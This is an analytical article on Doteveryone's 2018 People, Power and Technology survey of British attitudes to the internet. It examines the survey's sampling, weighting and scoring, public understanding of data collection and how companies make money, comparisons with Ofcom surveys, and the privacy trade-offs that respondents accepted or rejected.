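# Doteveryone's 2018 survey of British attitudes to the internet and technology companies

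## Who ran the survey and how it was done

*People, Power and Technology* was a study of what people in Britain thought about the internet and technology companies, and how much they knew about the way those companies work. The research firm BritainThinks surveyed 2,538 people in December 2017 for Doteveryone, a London think tank, which published the results in two reports. Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology: The 2018 Digital Attitudes Report* (2018; the Attitudes Report) came out in February 2018. Two months later, *People, Power and Technology: The 2018 Digital Understanding Report* (Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher, 2018; the Understanding Report) used the same interviews to describe what people knew about data, prices, news and how internet companies make money. In the best-known result, half of respondents thought the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, but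 only 12% saw a very positive effect on society.

### Doteveryone and the turn away from skills

Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and independent member of the House of Lords, founded Doteveryone and announced it in her 2015 Dimbleby Lecture, which the BBC televised (Bellan, *DOT EVERYONE*). Doteveryone closed in May 2020. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and society, now keeps Doteveryone's research available (Doteveryone, *Five years fighting for better tech, for everyone*).

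Much of Doteveryone's work in its first two years concerned digital skills, meaning the ability to use the internet for tasks such as searching, shopping or filling in a form. Lane Fox also chaired Go ON UK, a partnership of ten large companies and public bodies that tried to get everyone online. Age UK London's *Past Projects* (2015, later updated) dates Go ON UK's merger with Doteveryone to April 2016. In March 2017, Milner's *The biggest news of the week…* (2017) still called Doteveryone a digital skills charity, and credited it with the five-skill measure that Lloyds Banking Group had just added to its yearly index of how Britons cope online.

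Doteveryone changed direction that July with *Moving beyond digital skills to digital understanding* (2017). It granted that people without digital skills lose access to job searches, transport information and school lunch payments, but argued that skills do not prepare anyone to question the internet or adapt as it changes. Its new goal was "digital understanding", which it defined as knowing the implications of using the internet, as distinct from being able to use it.

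Lane Fox made the argument in the House of Lords on 7 September 2017, in a debate on "the case for improved digital understanding at all levels of United Kingdom society". Hansard (2017), the official record of Parliament, has her full speech. She began with a success, that 91% of people in the UK could use the internet, then gave evidence that many of them lacked judgement online. Nearly all internet users could work a search engine, but only half could tell the results from the adverts. About two-thirds of people with digital skills could shop and bank online, but a third of those made no checks before typing in personal or financial details. She described skills as tangible and teachable one task at a time, and understanding as something that takes a lifetime and differs from person to person. She wanted ministers to have this understanding too, and complained of politicians who proposed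 to scrap end-to-end encryption, which keeps private messages private. She asked for a formal network of public organisations to build the nation's understanding, in addition to the work on skills.

Only some peers took up Lane Fox's distinction between understanding and skills. Baroness Kidron called it an error to equate the two, and Lord Giddens accepted the distinction outright. Lord Baker instead spoke about the shortage of technicians and the decline of computing in schools, and Earl Cathcart about a broadband speed of 0.3 megabits per second at his home in Norfolk. The House of Lords Library's *Digital Skills in the United Kingdom* (2017), the briefing prepared for members, used the older term and cited a Lloyds estimate that 11.5 million people still lacked basic digital skills. That estimate can be reconciled with Lane Fox's 91%, because a person can have some of the five basic skills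 without having them all.

By the time BritainThinks began interviewing in December, Doteveryone had been arguing for five months that the public lacked understanding, and its founder had told Parliament so. An organisation with a settled view therefore chose the questions and decided what counted as understanding. That doesn't make the percentages wrong, but the Understanding Report depends heavily on how Doteveryone defined understanding.

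### The people and the money

Catherine Miller, Ollie Sheldrick and Alex Lemon led the research at Doteveryone. Miller and Rachel Coldicutt wrote both reports, the first with Abbey Kos and the second with Hannah Kitcher, and Jacob Ohrvik-Stott did further analysis for the second. Cordelia Hay and Max Templer of BritainThinks conducted the surveys and focus groups. Miller and colleagues thanked staff of the Oxford Internet Institute, Nesta, the Good Things Foundation and the Office for National Statistics for their help with the definition of digital understanding.

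In the Attitudes Report, Doteveryone named four financial supporters: the BBC, the telecoms company BT, the software company Sage and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. It said its partnership with the BBC had paid for this work. The Understanding Report, which is based on the same interviews, lists the other three funders but omits the BBC without explanation. Some of these funders had an interest in the subject. BT sells internet connections, and the BBC publishes online news, one of the survey's topics. Nothing in either report suggests that a funder shaped the questions, but Doteveryone did not say what part, if any, the funders played.

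### Focus groups, screens and telephones

BritainThinks began by holding focus groups in July 2017, some online and some face to face, with 32 participants from Watford and Leeds. The quotations in both reports come from these participants. Researchers can use a group this small to learn how somebody reasons about terms and conditions or a smartphone habit, and to help word a questionnaire, but not to measure how common a view is. The quotations that appear next to percentages in the reports therefore only illustrate those figures.

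The main survey came five months later, in two parts. From 4 to 6 December, BritainThinks questioned 2,038 internet users online (the online sample). From 8 to 20 December, it phoned another 500 people on landlines and mobiles (the telephone sample), screening them so that none used the internet more than once a week. An online survey misses almost all such people, and a study of British attitudes to the internet should include them.

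Both samples answered what Doteveryone called "overarching questions" about attitudes to the internet, but only the online sample answered the detailed questions about understanding and use. Doteveryone did not classify each question individually, but the broad question of whether the internet had made life better or worse fits the first description, and questions about which data companies collect fit the second.

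The findings on understanding describe internet users, not the whole adult population, though the reports' wording often obscures this. Miller and colleagues wrote, for instance, that almost a quarter "of the population" did not know how online services get their money, and that they had surveyed "the UK population" to see what level of understanding people reach. If only the online sample answered, "internet users" would have been accurate. In early 2017, about 4.8 million UK adults had never been online, and just over half of them were 75 or older (Office for National Statistics, 2017). They probably knew less than average about online data collection, in which case the published gaps in understanding are, if anything, smaller than those in the whole population.

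### Weighting

BritainThinks weighted the answers by gender, age and region, counting some more and others less so that the sample matched official population figures. When it combined the two samples, it made a further adjustment for people who rarely or never went online. The 500 of them interviewed by telephone made up 19.7% of all respondents, well above the group's share of British adults.

Doteveryone cited 2017 data from the Office for National Statistics for that share but did not give the figure, which could have come from either of two releases. The release on internet access (Office for National Statistics, 2017) reported that 88% of adults in Great Britain used the internet at least weekly, leaving 12% who used it less often or not at all. This is the closer match to the survey's screening rule, although someone who went online exactly once a week could join the telephone sample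 and was also counted in the 88%. The release on internet users, which covers the whole UK and draws on a much larger survey, reported that 89% of adults had been online in the previous three months, leaving 11%. Its definition of use is much looser, so someone who went online only once a month counted as a recent user but could also join BritainThinks's telephone sample.

Both figures put the group at a little over a tenth of adults, so the choice between them makes little difference. If the group is 12% of adults, each telephone answer counts as about 0.6 of an answer in the combined results and each online answer as about 1.1, before the adjustments for gender, age and region.

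An example with invented figures shows the effect of this weighting. Suppose 54% of the online sample and 14% of the telephone sample agree with a statement. If every respondent counts equally, about 1,101 people online and 70 by telephone agree, which is 1,171 out of 2,538, or 46%. If the telephone group instead stands for a tenth of adults, the total is 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 14, or 50%, which is four points higher with the same answers. If it stands for 12% of adults, the total is 49%.

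### What "nationally representative" promises

The launch post for Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018) and both reports describe the survey as "nationally representative". This means that, after weighting, the results reflect the right proportions of men and women, age groups and regions and, in the combined figures, of people who are and are not regularly online. It does not mean that BritainThinks drew names at random from the whole population, or that the results reflect the right proportions for other traits, such as education, income or interest in technology.

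Income is a fair test of how much an unrepresentative sample could matter, because it affected the answers. In December 2017, 57% of wealthier respondents thought the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, against 43% of the poorest. If the sample had ten percentage points too many wealthier people and ten too few of the poorest, the overall result would be too high by a tenth of the 14-point difference, or 1.4 points, which is tolerable. A trait more strongly linked to the answers would cause a larger error. When the question is what people know about the internet, familiarity with it is probably such a trait.

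Chance also affects the results. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error around a percentage is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion who gave the answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, at about 2.2 percentage points either way for the 2,038 people online and about 4.4 for the 500 on the telephone. For the two combined, with the telephone group weighted to 12%, it is about 2.0, so the telephone interviews added little precision, but they did improve coverage. The margin is much wider for small groups, and would be about seven points for a figure based on 200 young people.

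These margins assume random selection, and Doteveryone did not state how BritainThinks found its respondents. Completing 2,038 interviews in three days suggests an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. If so, the margins are only a guide, because they account for chance in who was selected but not for differences between people who volunteer for online surveys and people who do not. Volunteers may well be more comfortable online than other internet users of the same age and region, in which case the survey would overstate what the ordinary user knew. A bigger sample from the same panel would not fix this. Weighting also widens the true margin somewhat, because it counts some respondents more than others.

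Doteveryone published the data behind the Understanding Report on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a repository named People-Power-Tech, under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse. The two reports almost always give percentages without the number of people who answered, so readers have to check the data to find out whether a figure covers both samples or only one.

### The repeat in 2020

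Lane Fox introduced the Attitudes Report as the first of an annual series, but the next survey of the public came two years later. Doteveryone's *Introducing People, Power and Technology* (February 2020) explained that attitudes needed measuring again because so much had happened since the first survey, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data and the new European data protection law. The new survey would cover fewer topics in more depth.

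BritainThinks again did the fieldwork. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Kitcher and colleagues, 2020) describes an online survey of more than 2,000 UK adults aged 18 and over, conducted from 25 February to 1 March 2020. Eight focus groups with 30 participants from England and Scotland followed by video call on 24 and 25 March, just after the first pandemic lockdown began, so only the quotations date from the lockdown. The funders were new: the government department for digital affairs and its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Scottish Government, Innovate UK, the computing institute BCS, the accountancy firm PwC and the energy supplier Bulb. According to the report, funders do not influence Doteveryone's priorities or policy positions.

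Two changes in method complicate any comparison between the 2017 and 2020 results. The 2020 survey had no telephone sample, so it missed people who seldom or never went online, and BritainThinks added socio-economic group to the weighting. The fairest comparison would be between the 2020 results and the 2017 online sample alone, not the combined online and telephone figures.

The largest shift in attitudes that Miller and colleagues reported was a fall from 50% to 38% in the share who thought the internet had made life a lot better for people like them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points between two samples of this size. The lack of a telephone sample in 2020 does not explain the fall either. People who rarely go online would presumably be less enthusiastic about the internet, so leaving them out should have raised the 2020 figure. If the 50% came from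 the online and telephone samples combined, the fall among internet users was probably more than 12 points.

Comparisons of knowledge are much weaker. In the February post, Doteveryone promised to revisit the main gaps from 2018 and see how they had changed. In May, Miller and colleagues wrote that they had not directly compared the two years' questions because the technology had moved on. They still described awareness that companies use personal data for advertising, for personalisation and for sale to others as significantly higher than in 2018, but warned in a footnote that the questions had a different structure and "cannot be directly compared". That warning is justified, because respondents may tick more boxes on a different list without having learned anything in between.

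## What people understood about data and how companies make money

Doteveryone had to devise its own test of the public's digital understanding because, in 2017, established measures covered digital skills but not understanding.

Miller and colleagues' Understanding Report distinguishes digital understanding from technical knowledge and digital skills. Doteveryone's slogan for digital understanding is that it's "not about being able to code, it's about being able to cope". Someone with digital understanding who books a flight online knows the possible consequences of using the page, such as the company recording the visit or showing somebody else a different price. On this view, people should be able to know who has access to their data without reading Facebook's code, and should know whether an app makes money from their personal information without studying the company's accounts.

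Miller and colleagues argued that a simple screen hides most of what goes on behind it and that people can only understand products that companies make understandable, so they did not blame the public for what it failed to understand. A low score could mean that people had paid little attention or that companies had told them very little, and the survey can't show which.

### Four roles and three levels

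Doteveryone's model divides digital understanding among four roles: individual, consumer, worker and member of society. In each role a person can be "aware", "discovering" or "questioning". With targeted advertising, for example, an aware individual notices that other people see different adverts. A discovering individual connects the adverts to their own behaviour online and finds ways to deal with them, and a questioning individual finds ways to reduce the tracking behind them. For consumers, the model covers topics such as prices and how companies make money, and for workers, topics such as the effect of an online profile on a career. Members of society should know about filter bubbles, in which people see only news and opinion from one standpoint.

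Miller and colleagues compared the survey answers with the model and published these shares:

| Role | Aware | Discovering | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| Consumer | 57% | 16% | 0% |
| Worker | 57% | 47% | 3% |
| Member of society | 65% | 47% | 1% |

Doteveryone didn't expect most people to reach the highest level of understanding in every area. Someone on a tight budget has reason to learn about online pricing, and someone starting a career should know that employers look at social media profiles, but few people need all of this knowledge at once.

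The scoring is loose because people reach a level by understanding "at least some of" the four or five things listed for it, with no figure for how many. The shares at each level add up to 107% for workers and 113% for members of society, so some people must count at more than one level. The share of respondents who fell short of the lowest level as individuals is 30% if everybody at a higher level also counts as aware, but only 4% if nobody counts at more than one level, which the figures allow.

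The 0% for questioning consumers is odd. It must stand for less than half a percent of the 2,038 internet users in the online sample, or about ten people at most, yet the list for that level includes using several sources to check that a company is legitimate. It is hard to believe that so few people did that, so the scoring, at least for this level, must have been stricter than "some" suggests. Many of the entries at the higher levels also describe behaviour rather than knowledge. Someone who understood tracking perfectly but didn't bother to block it could score lower than someone who had installed a blocker on a friend's advice.

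### What people knew about collection

The answers to single questions are easier to interpret. Miller and colleagues' Attitudes Report found that 70% of the online sample, surveyed in December 2017, believed companies collect data about what they buy, and 68% believed the same about their searches and the websites they visit. Far fewer believed companies collect data about their internet connection (38%), what they do on other websites on the same device (28%) or information that other people share about them (17%).

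Miller and colleagues summarised the three lower figures by writing that "only a third" of people knew that companies collect data they have not actively chosen to share. That fraction matches neither the share who ticked at least one of the three items nor the share who ticked all three. At least 38% ticked one or more, because that many ticked the connection item, and as many as 83% could have done so if nobody ticked more than one. At most 17% ticked all three. The three figures average 28%.

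The claim also depends on whether data counts as handed over by people or taken by companies. Miller and colleagues count the websites a person visits as handed over, along with searches and purchases. But people don't actively provide a list of the sites they visit. If these sites belong with the data people never chose to share, at least 68% of internet users knew about some collection of this kind, about twice the published share.

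Two months later, Doteveryone used the same interviews to rate 70% of people "aware" as individuals. One of the four criteria for that level is knowing in general that companies collect data people don't actively enter. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a person could qualify by knowing about scams and noticing adverts. But the February summary makes the public seem much more ignorant than the April table does.

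### The five "blindspots"

In the Understanding Report, Miller and colleagues named five "blindspots", areas that they judged people to understand particularly poorly:

- **Adverts:** 45% did not know that what they enter on websites and social media can help companies target adverts.
- **Collection:** 83% did not know that companies can collect information that other people have shared about them.
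- **Prices:** 47% had not seen prices change when they searched repeatedly for an item, or noticed friends or family seeing a different price.
- **News:** 62% did not know that their connections on social media can affect the news they see.
- **Income:** 24% did not know how technology companies make money.

The 83% is everyone except the 17% who ticked the item about other people. Many of the 83% had probably never thought of it, but others may have doubted that anybody had shared anything about them, or hurried down the list. Distinguishing these groups would require a question with "no" and "don't know" as separate answers. The figure for news has a similar problem, because people who don't use social media would be right to say that their connections there don't affect what they read.

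Measured awareness of targeted advertising varied widely with the question. When asked what companies do with personal data, 70% of respondents recognised that they use it to target advertising. Almost a third did not realise that their past purchases can affect the adverts they see, and a fifth had not noticed adverts based on things they had viewed or searched for. These answers put awareness at about 70% to 80%, but Doteveryone chose the lowest figure, 55%, for its list.

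As for the other uses of data, 66% of people knew that companies use it to tailor information to a person's tastes, 56% that they sell it to other companies and 21% that they use it to set the price a person pays. The 21% figure would have been a better basis for the blindspot about prices than the 47% who said they hadn't noticed prices changing, because people who had never met a changing price might still know all about the practice. Miller and colleagues cited only "some reporting" that browsing history can push up the cost of products such as flights, which does not establish how many shoppers had ever faced this. Using the 21% figure would have put the blindspot at 79% of people, though again some of those who left the box empty may have known about the practice.

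Miller and colleagues also treated "dynamic" and "discriminatory" pricing as the same thing. An airline that raises a fare for everyone as seats run out is using dynamic pricing, which needs no personal data. Charging one customer more because of their browsing history is discriminatory pricing. Among respondents who had noticed prices rising, 33% attributed it to availability and 32% to the number of people searching, and they may have been right. 43% thought the company believed they would pay more. Since 53% of the online sample had noticed different prices, this group makes up at most about 23% of the sample, close to the 21% who knew that data can affect prices.

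### How companies make money

Most respondents knew that advertising helps to fund search engines (64%) and social media (62%). Far fewer knew about less visible sources of income. A quarter thought endorsements help to fund blogs and video blogs, and 8% thought paid content helps to fund social media. Twenty-two percent believed that search engines fund themselves.

Only 43% of respondents thought search engines make money from selling data, 38% thought social media does, and 30% thought free apps do. All three figures are well below the 56% who agreed in general that companies can sell personal data. Some people evidently knew about the practice but didn't connect it to the services they used every day.

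It isn't clear that "selling data" was the correct answer. Google and Facebook make most of their money by selling ads targeted with personal data, and both deny selling the data itself. A respondent who knew this and left the box empty counted as unaware. The 24% who said they did not know how online services make money are a more reliable measure of ignorance, because they reported it themselves.

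### Phone conversations and eye movements

The list of things companies might collect included two items that Miller and colleagues considered false. In December 2017, 7% of respondents believed that companies collect phone conversations held near an internet device, and 5% believed that they collect eye movements across the screen.

False items help identify people who tick everything. If 6% of respondents did so, and *k* is the share of the rest who knew a true item, the published figure is 0.06 + 0.94*k*. A published 70% then means that 68% of the rest knew the item, and a published 17% means that 12% did. Indiscriminate ticking therefore did little to inflate the results. The false items can't detect the opposite error, in which people leave a box empty because they are unsure or in a hurry.

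The belief about conversations was not plainly false either. Smart speakers were already on sale in Britain, and they send a company recordings of what people say after the device hears its wake word, or thinks it has. Those recordings could include a phone call in the same room. There was no good evidence for the stronger belief that phones listen to ordinary conversation in order to choose adverts. The survey item fits either belief, so some of the 7% may have been marked wrong for an accurate belief. Eye movements made a better false item, since an ordinary website could not follow a reader's gaze without access to a camera.

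By 2020, Miller and colleagues counted voice data, along with fingerprints and faces, as something companies really collect. They saw it as a sign of limited understanding that only 38% of people believed this, and that only 37% believed companies collect finger movements on a screen. Although a voice sample is not a phone conversation, the change shows how quickly the correct answers on this subject can go out of date. The suspicion about adverts has also lasted. Participants in Ofcom's *Adults Media Lives 2025* (2025), a small long-running interview study, thought their devices might be listening in order to target adverts at them.

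### Ofcom's survey of the same period

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asked about many of the same things two months before Doteveryone did. For Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2018), interviewers questioned 1,875 adults, 1,570 of whom went online, in September and October 2017. They told internet users that companies have many ways of collecting information about people, and asked which of five they knew of. Of these users, 69% knew about cookies (small files that websites leave on a device to record visits), 59% about collection from social media accounts, and 45% about smartphone apps that collect locations or interests. Overall, 83% knew of at least one method and 30% knew of all five.

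Ofcom's figure for cookies is almost identical to Doteveryone's 68% for websites visited. But companies also use cookies to follow people from one site to another, and only 28% of Doteveryone's respondents believed that companies collect data about their activity on other sites. People seem to have recognised the word without knowing exactly what cookies do. Ofcom's figures may slightly overstate awareness, because its interviewers first told people that companies collect data, and the list had no false items.

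Ofcom asked a harder question about income. Its interviewers asked how search engines are mainly funded without suggesting any answers, and 54% of adults got it right, 18% got it wrong and 28% were unsure. The share who got it right was ten points below the 64% in Doteveryone's survey, partly because Ofcom's figure includes people who never go online. Ofcom also found that 45% of all adults, but 50% of internet users, knew that advertising is YouTube's main source of income. A similar adjustment for search engines would close about half the gap with Doteveryone's figure. Knowledge also varied by social class. In managerial and professional households, 65% of adults knew how search engines make money, compared with 40% in the lowest group, which includes unskilled workers and people on state benefits.

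Endorsements gave a very different result. Ofcom named two popular vloggers, Zoella and Thatcher Joe, and asked why vloggers like these might say good things about a product. Three-quarters of those who used video-sharing sites said that a company might be paying them. Since 76% of internet users watched such sites, at least 57% of all internet users knew this, more than twice the 25% who told BritainThinks that endorsements help to fund blogs and vlogs. People could recognise that a familiar vlogger might be paid for a recommendation, but many did not think of the payment as a source of funding.

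People did worse when Ofcom asked them to apply what they knew to adverts. While 70% told BritainThinks that companies use data to target them, 58% of internet users understood that somebody else visiting the same website might see different adverts. When shown Google results with the label "Ad" beside the top two, 48% of search engine users gave payment as the only reason those results were there.

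In *People, Power and Tech*, a response for the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation, Micklethwaite wrote that Ofcom's findings supported Doteveryone's. Ofcom's findings do support Doteveryone's on cookies and, roughly, on search engines, but on endorsements they suggest that Doteveryone's question greatly understated what people knew. The charity was not a detached judge, since its staff had commented on the model of digital understanding.

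### What later surveys found

When Doteveryone repeated the survey in 2020, Miller and colleagues found much higher awareness. 85% of people believed organisations collect information through searches and purchases, 71% through their use of social media and 60% through smart devices at home. 79% knew that data was used to target advertising, 75% that it was used to personalise information and 72% that it was sold to other companies. Awareness that organisations collect information that other people share rose most sharply, from 17% to 57%.

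Some of that rise may be real, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal involved an app that collected data about its users' Facebook friends as well as the users. But a jump of 40 points in just over two years is too large to credit to learning alone. The questions had also changed, and the 2020 report's description of this item mentions social media as an example, which would help people recognise what it meant.

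In 2020, three-quarters of people said that organisations use data to personalise information, yet 41% agreed that they would see the same search results as other people on most search engines, and only 24% disagreed. This mismatch is good reason to distrust the boxes people ticked. The share who knew that companies make money from advertising had hardly changed. More people thought that companies sell data, at 51% for both search engines and social media and 40% for free apps. Between 14% and 20%, depending on the service, still didn't know how the companies make money.

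Ofcom has asked about data collection more consistently and found no improvement. In its *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), based on interviews in 2024, 68% of internet users had heard of cookies, compared with 71% in 2018, and 58% knew that companies collect data through social media accounts, compared with 60%. Only a third knew all four collection methods on the current list. Many more, 85%, knew that websites and apps use algorithms to choose what each person sees, but only 51% of search engine users could correctly explain sponsored results.

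The pattern by age has reversed. In 2017, only 25% of internet users aged 65 to 74 knew that smartphone apps collect data on locations or interests, compared with 45% of all internet users. In 2024, 61% of over-65s knew this, compared with only 45% of people aged 16 to 24. Over-65s were also more likely to know about cookies (80% compared with 55%). Part of the change may be because people who already knew about data collection have since turned 65. Ofcom also moved these questions to an online panel, whose older members are probably more at ease with the internet than most people their age, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks.

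Ofcom questioned 7,533 adults between September and November 2025 for its newest survey. Its summary, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), covers confidence and practical tests but gives no figures on data collection. 81% of online adults felt confident they could recognise advertising. When asked what they would do with a scam email, 82% chose a safe response, down from 88% in 2022. However, Ofcom treats this year's trends as only indicative because its methods changed.

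## The trade-offs people accepted and those they rejected

People's views on data collection do not depend only on how much they know about it, so BritainThinks asked about attitudes as well as knowledge. In the answers, the word "trade-off" covers three different situations. People may give up some privacy for a service and think it a good bargain. They may be resigned to a bargain they dislike because they have no real alternative. Or they may reject a hypothetical bargain that an interviewer describes. A reader who confuses these could conclude from the same survey either that the public accepts what technology companies do or that it rejects it.

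### Benefit to oneself and benefit to society

In the survey's best-known result, 50% said the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, while 12% saw a very positive effect on society. Miller and colleagues also reported that 32% thought it had made life a little better for people like them, and 44% saw a fairly positive effect on society. With these milder answers included, most answers to each question were positive, at 82% and 56%, and the gap shrinks from 38 points to 26. Only 6% thought the internet had made life worse for people like them, while 20% saw a negative effect on society.

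The wording of the questions may explain some of the remaining gap. In the 2020 survey, Miller and colleagues asked about the internet's effect on society "over the past five years" but gave no period when asking about its effect on people's own lives. If BritainThinks used the same wording in 2017, respondents could have considered twenty years of convenience when judging the effect on themselves, but only the last five years, including the arguments about fake news, when judging the effect on society.

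Miller and colleagues wrote that Britain does not divide into "tech-lovers and luddites", because the same people hold both attitudes. In December 2017, 78% credited the internet with helping people to keep in touch and 66% thought it made them less likely to speak face to face. These shares add up to 144%, so at least 44% thought both, provided everybody answered both questions. The evidence for a sharper conflict is weaker. At least 26% thought the internet good for people like them without calling its effect on society positive, but the share who thought it good for themselves and bad for society could be anything from 2% to 20%.

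Wealthier people were more positive about the internet in both surveys. In 2017, 57% of people on higher incomes said it had made life "a lot" better for them, compared with 43% of those less well off. In 2020, the figures were 85% and 75%, but these also included people who said "a little" better. The two sets of figures therefore don't support Doteveryone's statement in 2020 that the gap had widened.

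In the 2020 survey as a whole, 81% thought the internet had made life better for people like them and 58% saw a positive effect on society, much the same as before. But people were less enthusiastic about the benefit to themselves. The share answering "a lot better" had fallen to 38%, so the share answering "a little better" must have risen from 32% to about 43%. People were almost as optimistic about technology's future effect on society (50%) as about its future effect on their own lives (53%).

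### Worth it, or no choice?

In December 2017, 46% of respondents disliked companies collecting information about them but thought the quality and convenience of the services made it worthwhile. And 47% felt they had no choice but to sign up to online services, even where they had concerns, while 43% said it didn't matter whether they trusted organisations with their data because they needed to use them in their daily lives.

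Miller and colleagues reported the 46% in a chapter called "Digital Disempowerment", just after stating that people feel powerless, which is odd because these respondents had said the trade-off was worth it. The statement also combined an objection to data collection with the view that the services were worth it, so the 54% who did not agree could include people who had no objection as well as people who objected and thought the services did not make up for it.

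Academic work on privacy offers two main ways to interpret these answers. One is the "privacy calculus", which *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a study of data donation in Switzerland, explains as people sharing data when the benefits seem worth the risks and holding back when the risks feel too high. People weigh these only roughly, because they have limited attention and usually don't read privacy policies. On this view, the 46% had decided, however grudgingly, that the benefits were worth the risks.

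The other explanation is digital resignation, which Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define as the condition of people who want to control the information that digital entities have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. On this view, the 47% signed up without approving. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) distinguishes resignation from indifference and from privacy fatigue, the exhaustion that follows repeated decisions and data breaches.

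Draper and Turow define resignation as wanting control but feeling unable to get it, and BritainThinks asked about both. In December 2017, 91% thought it important to be able to choose how much data they share with companies, and 47% felt they had no choice but to sign up to services despite concerns, so at least 38% must have held both views. That is a reasonable but rough minimum for resignation among the internet users surveyed, because almost anybody will agree that choice is important and people's concerns about a service need not be about data.

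The same arithmetic can't show whether anyone who found data collection "worth it" also felt they had "no choice", because 46% and 47% add up to only 93%. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 46%, and Miller and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of one answer by the other. But one person can consistently hold both views. Suppose someone rates the benefit of a messaging service at 10 and the harm from its data collection at 4. Joining leaves them 6 better off than staying out, so it is worth it. A version that collected much less data, with a harm of 1, would leave them 9 better off, but no company offers it, so they can choose only between the existing terms and no service.

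The more people depend on a service, the more likely they are to object to a trade-off and accept it anyway. In December 2017, 52% said they could not get through everything they had to do each day without the internet, and half of under-25s said they felt under pressure to use social media. One focus group participant called data collection "very invasive" but added that "we all want to use those sites so we tick the box". Rachel Coldicutt, Doteveryone's chief executive, told the House of Lords Communications Committee in May 2018 that people found it hard to refuse Facebook's terms, partly because the terms were long and difficult and partly because the site was so much a part of their lives (transcript, *The internet*, 2018).

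Draper and Turow would probably not take "worth it" at face value. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) summarises them as arguing that companies cultivate helplessness through complicated policies, superficial controls and an emphasis on convenience. Someone who says data collection is worth it for the convenience may therefore be speaking out of resignation. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, likewise describe a social structure that encourages people to accept data accumulation as inevitable. This argument has some merit, but if even "worth it" counts as resignation, it's hard to see what answer would count as acceptance.

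Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, makes a different objection to the privacy calculus: people can't weigh risks they can't estimate. To test this, Cofone ran an online experiment on whether people would rather commit themselves in advance or stay free to change their minds. Participants preferred to stay free, as people unsure of the risk would have reason to, whereas people who give data away through weakness of will would have reason to commit. Cofone also reviews an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. Whether people think a trade is worth it therefore depends heavily on whether their data is private to begin with, and online, companies usually collect it by default.

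Doteveryone's own model is another reason to doubt that the 46% had thought much about the trade-off. Miller and colleagues listed "considering the trade-offs in sharing their data in order to use services" among the criteria for a "questioning" individual, a level that only 6% of people reached. The scoring was loose, but many people evidently judged the trade-off without meeting Doteveryone's standard for having considered it.

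### Terms and conditions

In December 2017, 58% of respondents signed up to services without reading the terms and conditions, and 51% signed up without understanding the terms when they did try to read them. While 43% saw no point in reading terms because they believed companies do what they want anyway, 25% felt no need to understand them because they trusted technology companies to do the right thing. Since people may skip the terms out of either trust or distrust, a company can't assume that those who click to accept them approve of them.

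People were less fatalistic about privacy settings. Miller and colleagues found that 42% wanted to do more to change theirs but didn't know how, and 25% thought it pointless because companies would get round them. One likely reason is that users can change a setting, at least in principle, but can't negotiate a contract.

### Four scenarios

BritainThinks also described four situations and asked people how acceptable they were. In its web version of the Attitudes Report, Doteveryone sets each pair of results beside its scenario:

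| Gain | Loss | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online retailer gives lower-income local families free one-day delivery | Local shops close | 19% | 69% |
| The council saves money by moving all its services online, and cuts council tax | Some residents find the services difficult to use | 36% | 56% |
| A bank spends more on protecting customers from fraud and cybercrime | The local branch closes | 31% | 61% |
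| None given | A delivery driver loses a full-time job and can find only online delivery work with no guaranteed hours | 19% | 72% |

Miller and colleagues inferred that people "do not want digital technologies to create disruption" at the expense of communities and social structures. They qualified this with "it seems", but in their recommendations they wrote without qualification that people found trade-offs between innovation and their communities unacceptable.

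The driver's case is not a trade-off, because nobody in it gets cheaper parcels or quicker deliveries. The question also doesn't present technology as the cause of the redundancy. The 72% were objecting to a misfortune, so their answer doesn't show how much disruption they would accept in return for a benefit.

In the other cases, acceptance was highest where respondents would gain most directly, through a cut in their own council tax, and lowest where lower-income families would get the free delivery. The losses also differed, since some residents would struggle with the council's website, whereas the shops and the bank branch would close. Either difference could explain the results. The losses are also much more definite than some of the gains. A closed branch is easy to picture, but "more investment" in fraud protection could reduce thefts sharply or hardly at all.

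BritainThinks could have tested whether people objected to digital disruption in particular by giving half the sample a different cause for the same loss. If 69% had also objected to a new supermarket that closed the local shops, the obvious conclusion would be that people like having local shops. The 2017 question also did not require people to say what they would give up to keep the shops open. BritainThinks used a fairer format for its 2020 questions about regulation, in which, as Miller and colleagues show, people chose between two policies that each had a stated drawback.

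The best support for Miller and colleagues' inference is their remark that poorer people found the scenarios especially unacceptable. Lower-income families would have received the free delivery, so some of those who stood to gain apparently rejected the offer. But Miller and colleagues gave no figures for this, and poorer people may have objected because they rely more on shops within walking distance.

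Almost three-quarters of people regularly shopped or banked online, so many of those who objected to closures must have done so too. Thousands of online orders may close a shop, but no single customer can save it by making the trip instead. Someone can therefore shop online and object to the closures without being hypocritical. This is also a good explanation of why people rated the internet higher for themselves than for society. The scenarios support a more modest conclusion than Miller and colleagues claimed. Most people would not accept these particular losses for these particular gains, though more than a third would accept the council's trade-off.

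### Would clearer terms help?

In December 2017, 89% of respondents thought companies should do more to make their terms and conditions clear. Miller and colleagues therefore recommended plain English terms that explain how a service works and how it uses personal information. But 43% saw no point in reading terms, so at least 32% must have held both views. Clearer wording alone would do little for these people, who doubted that companies would keep to the terms.

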